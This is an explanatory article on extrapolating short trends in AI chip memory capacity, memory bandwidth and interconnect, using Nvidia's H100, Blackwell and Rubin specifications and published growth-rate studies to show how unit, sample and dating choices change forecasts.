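# How Reliable Are Forecasts That Extend Short Trends in AI Chip Memory, Bandwidth and Interconnect?

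## What is being extrapolated, and why forecasters do it

An AI accelerator is a chip that does most of the arithmetic in large AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Makers publish specifications for each accelerator. AI forecasters are particularly interested in its memory capacity (how many bytes it holds), its memory bandwidth (how many bytes per second its processor can read from that memory) and its interconnect (the links that carry data to and from other accelerators). They list one of these figures for successive chips, calculate its yearly growth rate, and project that rate forward to estimate how large and how fast AI models could be in, say, 2031.

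### What the figures mean for a running model

A large language model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, at 140 gigabytes (GB) when each weight takes 16 bits, or two bytes. The weights need to be in the accelerator's own memory, because fetching them from the host computer's memory or from a disk would slow the model badly, as the research institute Epoch AI explains in *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). Ma and Patterson (2026) write in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that "Memory capacity determines the minimum hardware to hold a model." Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 GB, so Llama 3 70B needs at least two of them. One package of Nvidia's current chip,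 Rubin, has 288 GB according to Nvidia, which is enough to hold the model.

Bandwidth limits how fast a model can reply. The model processes the whole prompt in one pass, then generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The processor has to read the weights again for every new token, and when it serves a single user, it uses each weight only once per read. Dividing the size of the weights by the bandwidth therefore gives the minimum time per token. Two H100s together read about 6.6 terabytes (TB) per second, so they need 21 milliseconds to read 140 GB of weights, which limits the user to 47 tokens a second. Rubin reads 19.2 TB per second, so it needs about 7 milliseconds and can produce at most roughly 137 tokens a second. Real systems are slower, since this calculation counts only the time spent reading the weights.

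Serving one user this way leaves most of the chip's computing capacity idle. By Nvidia's figures, Rubin can do about 200 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but generating a token for one user needs only about one operation per byte. Operators therefore use batching, where the chip reads the weights once and computes the next token for many users together. But each conversation also needs its own memory for the key-value (KV) cache, a working record of the text so far, which the processor rereads at every step. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens of text and 42.9 GB at about 128,000. A Rubin package has 148 GB left after the weights are loaded, enough for about 113 of the short conversations or three of the long ones. Memory capacity therefore limits how many users can be served with each read of the weights, as well as whether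 a model fits.

Two techniques weaken the link between bytes and model size. Developers can store weights in fewer bits. At four bits each, the same 70 billion weights take 35 GB. They can also build a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights. Mixtral 8×7B, an openly released example, has 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion per token. All 46.7 billion still have to be in memory because the next token may need different ones. Memory capacity therefore limits the total number of weights in such models, while the number used per token matters more for speed.

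Interconnect matters when a model is too big for one accelerator. Engineers then split the weights across several accelerators, which each compute a share and exchange intermediate results many times per token. The H100's version of NVLink, Nvidia's own link between GPUs, carries 900 GB per second, which Epoch AI puts at seven times the bandwidth of the general-purpose PCI Express connection. Rubin's version carries 3 TB per second, but this is less than a sixth of the rate at which the chip reads its own memory, so splitting a model always adds overhead. Ma and Patterson point out that when a model generates text, the messages between chips are small and frequent, so the delay on each message matters more than bandwidth. This complicates fitting a trend, and Nvidia's specification table for Rubin gives NVLink's bandwidth but not its delay.

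### From memory stack to rack

The memory in these forecasts is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An HBM stack is a pile of memory dies, each a single piece of silicon, with a very wide connection to the processor next to it. According to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, more than a thousand wires connect the processor to one stack of HBM3E, a type of HBM. Wiring that dense only works over a very short distance, so the stacks have to sit right against the processor's edge. Only two of the processor's four edges are available, because the others carry its remaining connections.

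That leaves chip designers three ways to add memory. They can wait for a newer type of HBM, with denser dies and faster signalling. They can pile more dies into each stack, which adds capacity. Or they can put more stacks around the processor, which adds both capacity and bandwidth. Nvidia has used all three. Ma and Patterson list five stacks on the A100 and H100 and eight on Blackwell and Rubin. Dividing capacity by stacks gives 16 GB per stack for the H100 and 36 GB for Rubin, so most of the increase came from higher-capacity stacks and the rest from adding stacks.

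Nvidia sells each accelerator as a package, which holds one or more compute dies surrounded by their HBM stacks. The H100 has one compute die, while Blackwell and Rubin have two, according to Nvidia's technical description of the Rubin platform. Tom's Hardware reported that the planned Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia showed in March 2026, would have four compute dies and 1 TB of HBM in a package. "Memory per chip" can therefore mean memory per die or per package, and these figures differ starting with Blackwell.

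The largest unit is the scale-up system, a group of accelerators with links fast enough to serve one model together. In its March 2026 keynote, Nvidia (2026) describes these systems growing from eight GPUs in one machine in 2016 to 16 in the following generation and 72 in a Blackwell rack. The standard H100 server, which preceded Blackwell, had only eight. Rubin uses the same 72-package rack design as Blackwell, which Nvidia calls Oberon, and a full rack holds 20.7 TB of HBM. At two bytes per weight, a model of about ten trillion weights would fill that memory, leaving almost no room for the data needed to serve users. Rubin Ultra is to use a larger rack named Kyber, with 144 packages.

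The products that come up most often in these forecasts are the following. The years are those of launch, or of planned launch.

| Generation | Accelerator | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | 2020 |
| Hopper | H100 | 2022 |
| Blackwell | B200 | 2024 |
| Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra (B300) | 2025 |
| Rubin | Rubin | 2026 |
| Rubin | Rubin Ultra | 2027 (planned) |

The "Ultra" products are upgrades within a generation. Hopper had one too, the H200, which the table leaves out. The 2027 date for Rubin Ultra comes from the plan Nvidia presented in March 2025, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. The date of its rack is disputed. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relayed SemiAnalysis's account of a delay, and *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reported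 Nvidia's denial.

### Why forecasters follow these numbers

Forecasters extend trends in chip specifications partly because the numbers are public. AI companies mostly keep the size of their best models secret, while Nvidia announces the memory of its accelerators a year or two before it sells them. Someone estimating how large the models of 2028 might be can therefore learn much more from Nvidia than from the companies that will train them.

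The numbers also measure what tends to run short. Ma and Patterson note that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Engineers call this gap the memory wall, and because of it, a forecast based only on arithmetic speed would overstate how quickly models can generate text. Epoch AI tracks the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 as a rough proxy for the world's total capacity to serve AI models. This total is easy to confuse with bandwidth per chip, but it grows much faster because it also rises with the number of chips sold.

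Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis go further and argue that developers enlarge their models to fill whatever HBM becomes available, so that memory is always the next bottleneck. If they are right, a forecast of memory is nearly a forecast of model size. But this is an industry analyst's observation, and they don't measure how closely model size has tracked memory capacity. A developer might also use the extra memory for longer conversations or larger batches without adding weights.

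The connection to training is looser. HBM has to hold the weights, the intermediate results of each layer, and the gradients and running statistics used to update the weights. Capacity therefore affects how many accelerators a model needs, and interconnect affects how well they work together; Google used 6,144 chips to train its PaLM model in 2022. But training does far more arithmetic per byte than writing a reply does, and as Patel and colleagues point out, it is more often limited by processor speed. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, makes up a growing share of training. Generating those attempts is the same token-by-token work as serving users and depends on bandwidth in the same way. A memory trend is therefore a better guide to the size of training runs now than it was when nearly all training consisted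 of learning to predict existing text.

### What it means to extend a trend

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year curves upward on an ordinary chart but makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed amount. Forecasters therefore plot the logarithm of each chip's figure against the chip's date and fit the straight line that passes closest to the points. The slope gives the growth rate, and forecasters extend the trend by drawing the line further to the right.

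Two points are enough to show the arithmetic. The A100 of 2020 came with up to 80 GB of memory and the Rubin of 2026 has 288 GB, which is 3.6 times as much after six years. If *r* is the yearly growth rate, then

(1 + *r*)⁶ = 3.6, so *r* ≈ 0.24, or 24% a year.

Many forecasts give a doubling time instead, the number of years a quantity takes to double at a constant rate. The conversion is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*) = 0.693 / 0.213 ≈ 3.2 years.

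The two numbers are equivalent. Extending the trend another five years, to 2031, gives 80 × 3.6^(11/6), or about 840 GB per package.

A growth rate can be calculated from two data points or two hundred, and these series have close to the minimum. Nvidia released the A100, the H100 and Blackwell about two years apart and has since moved to a yearly schedule. In the March 2026 keynote, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Every single year, brand new architecture." The table above has six rows, including one for a planned product. Two of the six are upgrades of the previous product, so a forecaster who counts only new generations has four points. The record for rack-scale systems is even shorter because Nvidia's first 72-package rack arrived with Blackwell.

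Longer records exist. Epoch AI's 2023 study covered 47 accelerators going back to 2010, and Epoch AI now keeps data on more than 180. Forecasters often prefer the short list of flagships because most of those chips will never serve a frontier model, and many date from before anyone built accelerators around large language models. Even with 47 chips, the 2023 study gave growth rates for memory capacity and memory bandwidth but not for interconnect.

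A typical forecast takes three to six products released over about six years and projects their trend about five years ahead, almost as long as the record itself. The trend line from the A100 to Rubin puts memory per package at 840 GB in 2031. That already looks too low, because the Rubin Ultra package that Nvidia showed in March 2026, due on sale in 2027, has 1 TB.

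## What counts as one observation

A hardware series tracks one specification across successive generations of chip, with a pair (*t*, *x*) for each product, where *t* is a date and *x* is the value of the specification. Both numbers depend on choices that the chart doesn't show. For Rubin alone, Nvidia and the analysts who follow it have given four different memory bandwidths, and a forecaster could defend dates from early 2025 to late 2026. In a series of four or five points, one careless choice affects a quarter or a fifth of the data.

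### Per die, per package or per rack

"Rubin's memory" can mean 144 GB per compute die, 288 GB per package or 20.7 TB per rack. It can also mean 576 GB per "superchip", Nvidia's term for a board with two Rubin packages and one of its Vera processors. Any of these can make a sensible series if the forecaster uses the same one throughout.

News reports sometimes attach a figure to the wrong unit. When Nvidia first gave Rubin's memory bandwidth as 13 TB per second, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* attributed that figure to the whole rack. That cannot be right, because 13 TB per second spread over 72 packages would give each only 0.18 TB per second, about an eighteenth of an H100's bandwidth.

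Converting between units also introduces rounding errors. Nvidia's current page gives 19.2 TB per second for a package. Dividing the superchip's 38.5 by two gives 19.25, and dividing the rack's 1,400 by 72 gives 19.4. Nvidia also quotes 800,000 TB per second for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 20 per GPU. Copying the figure for the chosen unit is safer than calculating it from a larger one.

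Link speeds are further complicated because Nvidia adds the two directions together. SemiAnalysis, in *Jensen Math Changes Every Year*, gives the example of Blackwell's NVLink, which Nvidia quotes at 1.8 TB per second by adding 900 GB per second out of the chip to 900 GB per second in. Network engineers normally quote only one direction. The H100's 900 GB per second is also a two-way total, so someone who took the H100's figure from Nvidia and Blackwell's from a network engineer would record 900 for both and miss that the speed had doubled. If Nvidia has kept to its usual practice, Rubin's 3 TB per second is 1.5 TB per second in each direction.

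### What "NVL144" has meant

Nvidia names its racks after the number of GPUs that NVLink connects, but it has changed what it counts as a GPU, so the names don't form a consistent series. The Blackwell rack is called the NVL72 because it has 72 packages. According to Tom's Hardware, Jensen Huang said at Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2025 that "Blackwell was named wrong" because each package has two dies, and that Nvidia would count dies from Rubin onwards.

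The first Rubin rack was therefore named the NVL144, even though it had the same number of packages as the Blackwell rack (HotHardware, *Here's NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin AI Superchip*). A forecaster working from the names would have recorded a doubling in packages per rack that never happened. Nvidia went back to counting packages in late December 2025, according to SemiAnalysis's *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). In January 2026 it launched the same rack under the name Vera Rubin NVL72.

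Nvidia then reused "NVL144" with a different meaning. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* described the "Kyber NVL144" as a design for 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, this time counting each package as a GPU. The meaning of "NVL576" has also changed. In March 2025 it meant a single rack with 144 packages of four dies each, but Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) reported in *Nvidia* that a year later the company was using the name for a system that spans several racks. Counting the packages in each system avoids this confusion but requires looking up every rack's contents.

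### Four bandwidths for one chip

Even when measured per package, Rubin's reported memory bandwidth has changed three times. Nvidia first gave a figure of 13 TB per second at GTC in March 2025. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* put it at 20.5 TB per second.

That second number comes from analysts, but it fits what Nvidia was announcing at the time. Wang (2025), in *NVIDIA’s New Rubin CPX Targets Future of Large-Scale Inference*, reported that Nvidia quoted 1,700 TB per second for a planned rack. The rack was to combine 72 Rubin packages with 144 smaller chips called Rubin CPX, which read 2 TB per second each. At 20.5 per Rubin package, the total is

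72 × 20.5 + 144 × 2 = 1,764 TB per second.

At 13 per package it would be only 1,224, so Nvidia had evidently raised its target by then.

Nvidia launched Rubin at CES in January 2026 with memory bandwidth of 22 TB per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Nvidia's specification table, reproduced in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, also listed NVLink bandwidth of 3.6 TB per second per package and 260 per rack. Later in 2026, Nvidia lowered the figures on its product page. It cut memory bandwidth by 13% to 19.2 TB per second, and NVLink bandwidth by 17% to 3.0 per package and 216 per rack. Memory capacity stayed at 288 GB.

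Nvidia did not announce the edit, so its date is uncertain. Spheron's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 guide* notes that the cloud company copied the old figures from the page on 16 August. The new figures had appeared by 26 October, when HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) compared Nvidia's June and October documents. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) dates the edit to September, while TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) places it in the week before 29 October. Two forecasters who cite the same Nvidia page, one in July and one in November, could therefore have different values for their newest point.

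| When | Occasion | Memory bandwidth per package (TB/s) | Speed per connection (Gb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GTC conference | 13 | 6.3 |
| September 2025 | Rubin CPX announcement | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| January 2026 | CES launch | 22 | 10.75 |
| August to October 2026 | Edited product page | 19.2 | 9.375 |

The last column shows what was changing. A package's bandwidth is the number of HBM stacks, times the data connections per stack, times the speed of each connection. Rubin's eight stacks are HBM4, the successor to HBM3E, and have 2,048 data connections each. With eight bits to a byte, the final figure is

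8 × 2,048 × 9.375 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 19,200 GB per second.

The speeds for 2026 come from ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), and the two 2025 speeds come from running the same formula backwards. Every revision gives a different speed for the same set of connections. A specification like this can change late in development because it depends on how fast the memory can run reliably, whereas adding a stack would require redesigning the package.

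Nvidia made a deeper cut to a smaller Rubin system, the HGX Rubin NVL8, which has eight packages. According to ServerNews, Nvidia reduced its total memory bandwidth from 176 to 130 TB per second and its memory capacity from 2.3 to 2 TB. That is about 16 TB per second and 250 GB per package, noticeably less than in the 72-package rack. A series that lists "Rubin" without naming the system is therefore still ambiguous.

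### Why Nvidia changed the figures

According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia sought the increase to catch up with the memory bandwidth of AMD's MI450 series, and asked its memory suppliers for connections much faster than the HBM4 industry standard requires. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) gives a similar explanation and puts AMD's MI455X at 19.6 TB per second. TweakTown was relaying a post by SemiAnalysis, however, so the two accounts come from the same source. The article's 10% figure also doesn't match its stated baseline, the specifications of March 2025. Going from 13 to 22 TB per second is a rise of about 70%, while a 10% rise would fit a starting point of about 20.

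The best evidence for what caused the decrease is a prediction from February 2026, when Chu and colleagues reported that memory suppliers were struggling to reach the speed Nvidia had requested and said they expected the first shipments to come in closer to 20 TB per second. Nvidia's page still listed 22 TB per second six months later, and the final figure was 19.2. This makes the suppliers' difficulties a likely cause. According to TecStudio, an Nvidia representative told Wccftech that the earlier figures had been preliminary targets and that the new ones reflect what the system sustains in volume production. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* notes that Nvidia did not say whether problems with HBM4 caused the change.

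Slow memory would not explain the cut to NVLink, because NVLink is Nvidia's own technology and doesn't run through the HBM. The only explanation on record is Nvidia's general remark about preliminary targets. In the same edit, Nvidia raised the bandwidth of the rack's ordinary network connections from 28.8 to 32.4 TB per second, so it did not lower every figure out of caution.

Rubin's final bandwidth is 13% below the launch figure but 48% above the first announced figure, so its history doesn't support discounting announced figures by some typical amount. The error depends on which announcement the forecaster used, and in a short series an error in the newest point can move the fitted line a lot.

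### Which event dates the point

Each observation also needs a date, and Rubin has several possible dates. Nvidia has used the phrase "in production" loosely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production* reported Huang's announcement at CES in January 2026, with systems due in the second half of the year. In February, Nvidia shipped its first samples to customers. In a press release of 16 March, Nvidia (2026) described the Vera Rubin platform's seven chips as "in full production". On 31 May, Nvidia (2026) announced that the platform was "ramping into full production", which sounds like an earlier stage than the one claimed in March.

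Rubin reached customers later. On 21 July, Nvidia said that CoreWeave was the first AI cloud company to run and validate a Vera Rubin rack. *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson, 2026) puts the start of volume shipments in August and describes Rubin as available but scarce at four cloud companies in November. Volume shipments therefore began at least seven months after the first claim of production.

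Nvidia was still publishing 22 TB per second when it declared the chips in full production, and its page had not changed by mid-August, around the time volume shipments began. A forecaster who waited for the product to ship and then copied the figure from Nvidia's website could still have recorded a target instead of a final specification.

Wide use takes longer still. Microsoft had its first rack of GB200s, a Blackwell product, running in October 2024, according to *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026). OpenAI released its first model trained partly on such racks in December 2025, and its first trained entirely on them in February 2026. For a forecast about AI models, those dates may be more useful than the launch date, but they are harder to establish because AI companies choose what to disclose.

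Using the same event to date every chip matters more than which event is chosen. If every chip took the same time to go from launch to volume shipments, switching from launch dates to volume dates would shift the whole trend line in time without changing the growth rate. But using launch dates for older chips and the volume date for Rubin would lengthen the last interval by seven months and make growth look slower than it was.

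### Upgrades within a generation

One generation can also supply more than one value. The H200 uses the same processor design as the H100, but it has 76% more memory (141 GB instead of 80 GB) and reads 4.8 TB per second instead of 3.35.

The same thing happened with Blackwell. The original version in Nvidia's GB200 has 192 GB of memory per package, while Blackwell Ultra and Rubin both have 288 GB. A forecaster would therefore find a 50% increase when comparing Rubin with the first Blackwell, but none when comparing it with Blackwell Ultra. Rubin's bandwidth, by contrast, is 2.4 times Blackwell's even at the final 19.2 TB per second.

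A series can consistently use either the first product of each generation or the best one. Using the H100 for Hopper and Blackwell Ultra for Blackwell is inconsistent because the jump between them includes an upgrade that the Hopper figure leaves out. Rubin has the same problem until Rubin Ultra comes out.

### A rule for building a series

Before collecting any numbers, a forecaster should choose the unit, the class of product and the event that dates each point. For example, the series might be memory bandwidth per package for the first product of each generation, dated by the start of volume shipments. For links, the unit has to specify whether bandwidth is counted in one direction or both. The forecaster should leave out any chip that doesn't fit the definition, even if that shortens the series.

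Announced and shipped values then belong in separate columns, each with the date someone read it. Official GDP estimates change for years after the first release, and economists similarly keep the old versions alongside the new. Under the definition above, Rubin's shipped value is 19.2 TB per second, dated August 2026, even though Nvidia's page listed a different number that month. The 13, 20.5 and 22 TB per second figures go in the announced column with their own dates. Rubin Ultra has only announced values so far, so its shipped entry is blank.

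## Why the same chips give different growth rates

Forecasters can agree on every chip's specifications and still get different growth rates. Published growth rates for the memory bandwidth of a single accelerator range from 18% to 30% a year. Most of that gap comes from which chips are included, though in a short series the starting year can matter even more, and a confidence interval doesn't account for either choice.

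### The published rates

Epoch AI's 2023 study covered 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 that researchers had commonly used in notable machine learning experiments, including Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Google TPUs. Memory capacity doubled about every 4 years and bandwidth about every 4.1. To see how much these results depended on individual chips, Epoch AI used bootstrapping, drawing 1,000 random samples from the data and refitting the trend line to each. The middle 90% of the resulting doubling times ranged from 3 to 6 years for capacity and from 3 to 5 for bandwidth.

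These rates are now mainly of historical interest. The largest memory in the study was 128 GB, on AMD's MI250X, which is less than half of Rubin's. Epoch AI refers readers to its newer database, last updated on 19 November 2026. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, also from November 2026, uses that database to estimate that machine learning performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, but it gives no equivalent figure for memory or interconnect.

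The most detailed recent estimates come from a group at MIT. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected 102 Nvidia GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted one trend to all 102, another to the 18 that were the fastest of their year, and a third to the 47 that use HBM. They show their 90% confidence intervals on a chart, but anyone can approximate them from three published numbers: the growth rate *r*, the number of chips *n*, and R², the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for. With *b* = ln(1 + *r*), the standard error of the slope is

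*b* × √[(1 − R²) / (R² × (*n* − 2))].

For the memory capacity of the 18 flagships, *r* is 29.8% and R² is 0.96, so *b* is 0.261 and the standard error is 0.013. A range of 1.75 standard errors either side of *b* corresponds to growth of 27% to 33% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues used a more robust kind of standard error, so their intervals will differ a little.

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold. Every two years, arithmetic speed grew by a factor of 3.0, memory bandwidth by 1.6 and interconnect bandwidth by 1.4. The paper estimates memory capacity separately and finds that the capacity of a single GPU doubled every two years, or grew 41% a year, which is faster than any rate in the table below. Its bandwidth chart follows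 successive generations of memory and interconnect instead of individual accelerators, and it gives no confidence intervals.

The table converts all of these to yearly growth, with 90% intervals in brackets. Epoch AI's intervals come from its tenfold-growth times, which lose less precision to rounding than its doubling times do.

| Sample | Period | Points | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
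| Epoch AI, machine learning accelerators | 2010–2023 | 47 | 19% (13–26) | 18% (15–23) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all datacenter GPUs | 2007–2025 | 102 | 23% (21–26) | 23% (20–25) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, yearly flagships | 2007–2025 | 18 | 30% (27–33) | 30% (28–32) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, GPUs with HBM | 2016–2025 | 47 | 32% (27–37) | 27% (23–31) |
| Gholami and colleagues, server memory | 20 years | not stated | – | 26% |

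The flagship intervals don't overlap with the intervals for all datacenter GPUs, even though the larger sample includes every flagship. Intervals that don't overlap usually mean that two quantities grow at different rates, and "Nvidia's memory bandwidth" can refer to two quantities here, the best a customer could buy each year or the average of everything on the price list. Each interval measures only how closely the chosen chips follow their trend line. It gives the uncertainty in the line's slope, and a forecast for the next chip needs a wider prediction interval.

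### All chips or only the best

Nvidia sells cheaper datacenter GPUs alongside its flagships. Those from the H100's generation include the L4 and L40, which use GDDR, a less expensive type of memory that sits outside the processor's package. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that annual growth in both memory capacity and bandwidth was about 14 percentage points lower for GDDR chips than for HBM chips. More than half of the 102 GPUs in their sample use GDDR, so the growth rates for the full sample are lower than those for the flagships.

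A fitted line also gives every model equal weight, however many units Nvidia sold. The MIT dataset lists 14 models from the Kepler generation of 2012, several of which are variants of the same card, but only four from Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra. Del Sozzo and colleagues fairly criticise Epoch AI for giving too much weight to systems that few people use, but their own full sample has the same problem.

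Their paper mainly covers arithmetic speed, where the disagreement with Epoch AI is larger. For 16-bit operations, they find growth of 62% a year and Epoch AI finds 36%. They attribute the difference to Epoch AI's sample, which mixes many makers and types of device, and to its treatment of tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices, as a separate series. The treatment of tensor cores can't affect a memory trend, so the choice of devices is the likelier explanation for the gap in memory.

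The two extra years of data don't seem to explain the difference. Nvidia's C870 of 2007 had 1.5 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 77 GB per second. From the C870 to the H100 of 2022, which Epoch AI's study also included, capacity grew 30% a year and bandwidth 29%. A flagship series that ended before Blackwell would therefore have given nearly the same growth rates as one that ended in 2025.

Choosing better chips doesn't always produce a higher growth rate, though. Epoch AI also fitted trends to 1,948 ordinary GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, including many gaming cards. Their memory capacity grew 26% a year, doubling every 3.04 years. The machine learning accelerators had more memory than the typical GPU throughout, but their capacity grew 19% a year.

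The flagship series is the better match for forecasting the largest model that one package or rack can hold, because few developers of frontier models would serve them on an L4. A forecast about the average chip in service needs a series weighted by sales.

### Where the series starts

Moving the start of a trend by a year usually changes the growth rate little when there are 18 or more data points, but it can change the rate a lot when there are only four or five. Memory capacity is a good example. The first section's figure of 24% a year is the growth from the A100 to Rubin. Starting with the H100 instead gives 38%, because the A100 and H100 both had 80 GB, so dropping the A100 removes two years without growth.

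The growth rates in the next table all end at Rubin, which has 288 GB of memory and 19.2 TB per second of bandwidth, but start from different chips. Each rate uses only the first and last chips, dated by launch year. The P100, Nvidia's first datacenter GPU with HBM, had 16 GB of memory and 732 GB per second of bandwidth.

| Starting chip | Capacity growth per year | Bandwidth growth per year |
|---|---|---|
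| C870 (2007) | 32% | 34% |
| P100 (2016) | 34% | 39% |
| H100 (2022) | 38% | 55% |

Bandwidth has clearly grown faster in recent years. It rose about 2.4-fold from the H100 to the first Blackwell and 2.4-fold again from Blackwell to Rubin, each in two years. A forecaster could reasonably argue that the current pace is 55% a year and that including older chips understates it. But that estimate is based on only two generational changes, and the second includes the increase that Nvidia sought in order to catch up with AMD.

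A change of technology at the start of a series can also move capacity and bandwidth in opposite directions. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the P100 with the M10, a GDDR card from the previous generation. The P100 had more than twice the bandwidth but half the memory (16 GB against 32 GB). A series that begins with the first HBM chips therefore starts with relatively low capacity and high bandwidth. This helps explain why capacity grows five percentage points a year faster than bandwidth in the HBM sample, but at almost the same rate in the full sample.

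### Interconnect has almost no published rate

In 2023, Epoch AI had interconnect bandwidths for 45 chips but considered this too little data for a reliable growth rate. That sample seems large enough, since the same study estimated growth in arithmetic speed from the same number of chips.

The likely problem is that many chips use the same link standards. A GPU's connection speed depends on which version of a standard it uses, so a dozen GPUs with the same version of PCI Express all have the same speed in the data. The dataset contained only three kinds of link: PCI Express, Nvidia's NVLink and the one Google uses for its TPUs. NVLink had only reached its fourth generation by the H100. The 45 chips therefore probably provided no more than a handful of separate observations of how fast links improve.

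The growth rate for interconnect depends on which link is measured. Epoch AI reports that PCI Express bandwidth on these chips rose from 32 GB per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023, or 12% a year. If we instead take the fastest link on any chip, bandwidth rose from the same 32 GB per second to 900 on the H100 in 2022, or 35% a year. Gholami and colleagues report a 30-fold increase over 20 years, which works out to 19% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not estimate a rate for interconnect.

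Forecasts of NVLink bandwidth therefore use very few data points. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth grew by 35% a year using Nvidia's current figure for Rubin of 3 TB per second, and by 41% a year using the 3.6 TB per second that Nvidia published at launch.

### How number formats add growth

The format in which a chip stores numbers does not affect a series for memory capacity or bandwidth, because both are measured in bytes. It greatly affects arithmetic speed, and it matters for memory once a forecaster converts bytes into a number of model weights.

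The best-known example is "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive. In 2024, Nvidia presented a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing over eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues convert this to 138% a year, but object that the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit ones. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the change from 16 to 4 bits accounts for a factor of about four. The B200 figure also assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, which adds another factor of two. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year.

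Epoch AI's figures show a similar difference. When it introduced its hardware database, Epoch AI put growth in the raw number of operations per second at around 20% a year, with further gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. Its November 2026 rate is 1.6-fold a year, or 60% growth, which is three times as high.

The growth rate of memory also depends on whether capacity is measured in bytes or in weights. The P100's 16 GB holds 8 billion weights at 16 bits each, and the B200's 192 GB holds 384 billion at 4 bits each. Between these two chips, capacity grew 36% a year in bytes and 62% a year in weights. The extra growth came from using fewer bits per weight, and Epoch AI judges that there is now "little or no room to shrink further". If bytes keep growing at 36% a year, a forecast that extends the 62% would need weights of about one bit by 2032. It is safer to project bytes and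 state the assumed number of bits per weight separately.

### Per chip or all chips shipped

The highest bandwidth growth rate in circulation, by far, is 4.1-fold a year, but it is for the combined memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped since 2022, which is a different quantity from the one the other rates describe. Epoch AI estimated this rate in March 2026 and put the total at 70 million TB per second.

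Epoch AI calculated the total by multiplying each chip's quarterly shipments by its bandwidth, covering chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Nvidia's Hopper generation was the hardest part because the company's financial reports combine the H100 and H200, which have different bandwidths. Epoch AI modelled the switch from the H100 to the H200 as an S-shaped curve, fitted to public reports about production and sales. Varying the assumed versions of each chip gave a 90% range of 4.0-fold to 4.5-fold a year. This narrow range reflects uncertainty about specifications, not about whether the growth will last.

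Most of the growth in total bandwidth comes from selling more chips. Bandwidth per package rose 2.4-fold in the two years from the H100 to Blackwell, while growth of 4.1-fold a year multiplies total bandwidth by about 17 over two years. The remaining factor of seven must come from growth in the number of chips. Epoch AI also estimates that roughly 20 million chips had shipped by late 2025, which implies an average of about 3.5 TB per second per chip, close to that of the H100, a 2022 product.

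Starting the count in 2022 also raises the growth rate, because a running total that begins at zero grows quickly at first even if sales stay flat. If the five companies had shipped the same number of identical chips every year, the total would still have doubled in the second year.

Using 4.1-fold as a per-chip rate gives absurd results. After five years, one package would read 22,000 TB per second, as much as 16 full Rubin racks do today. Growth rates for other totals are easier to mistake for per-chip rates because they look more plausible. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 in the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which also combines better chips with higher sales.

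### Five years of compounding

The gap between 18% and 30% a year looks modest, but it builds up over the length of a typical forecast. Starting from Rubin's 19.2 TB per second in 2026, Epoch AI's doubling time of 4.1 years gives

19.2 × 2^(5/4.1) ≈ 45 TB per second in 2031.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate for flagships gives

19.2 × 1.296⁵ ≈ 70 TB per second.

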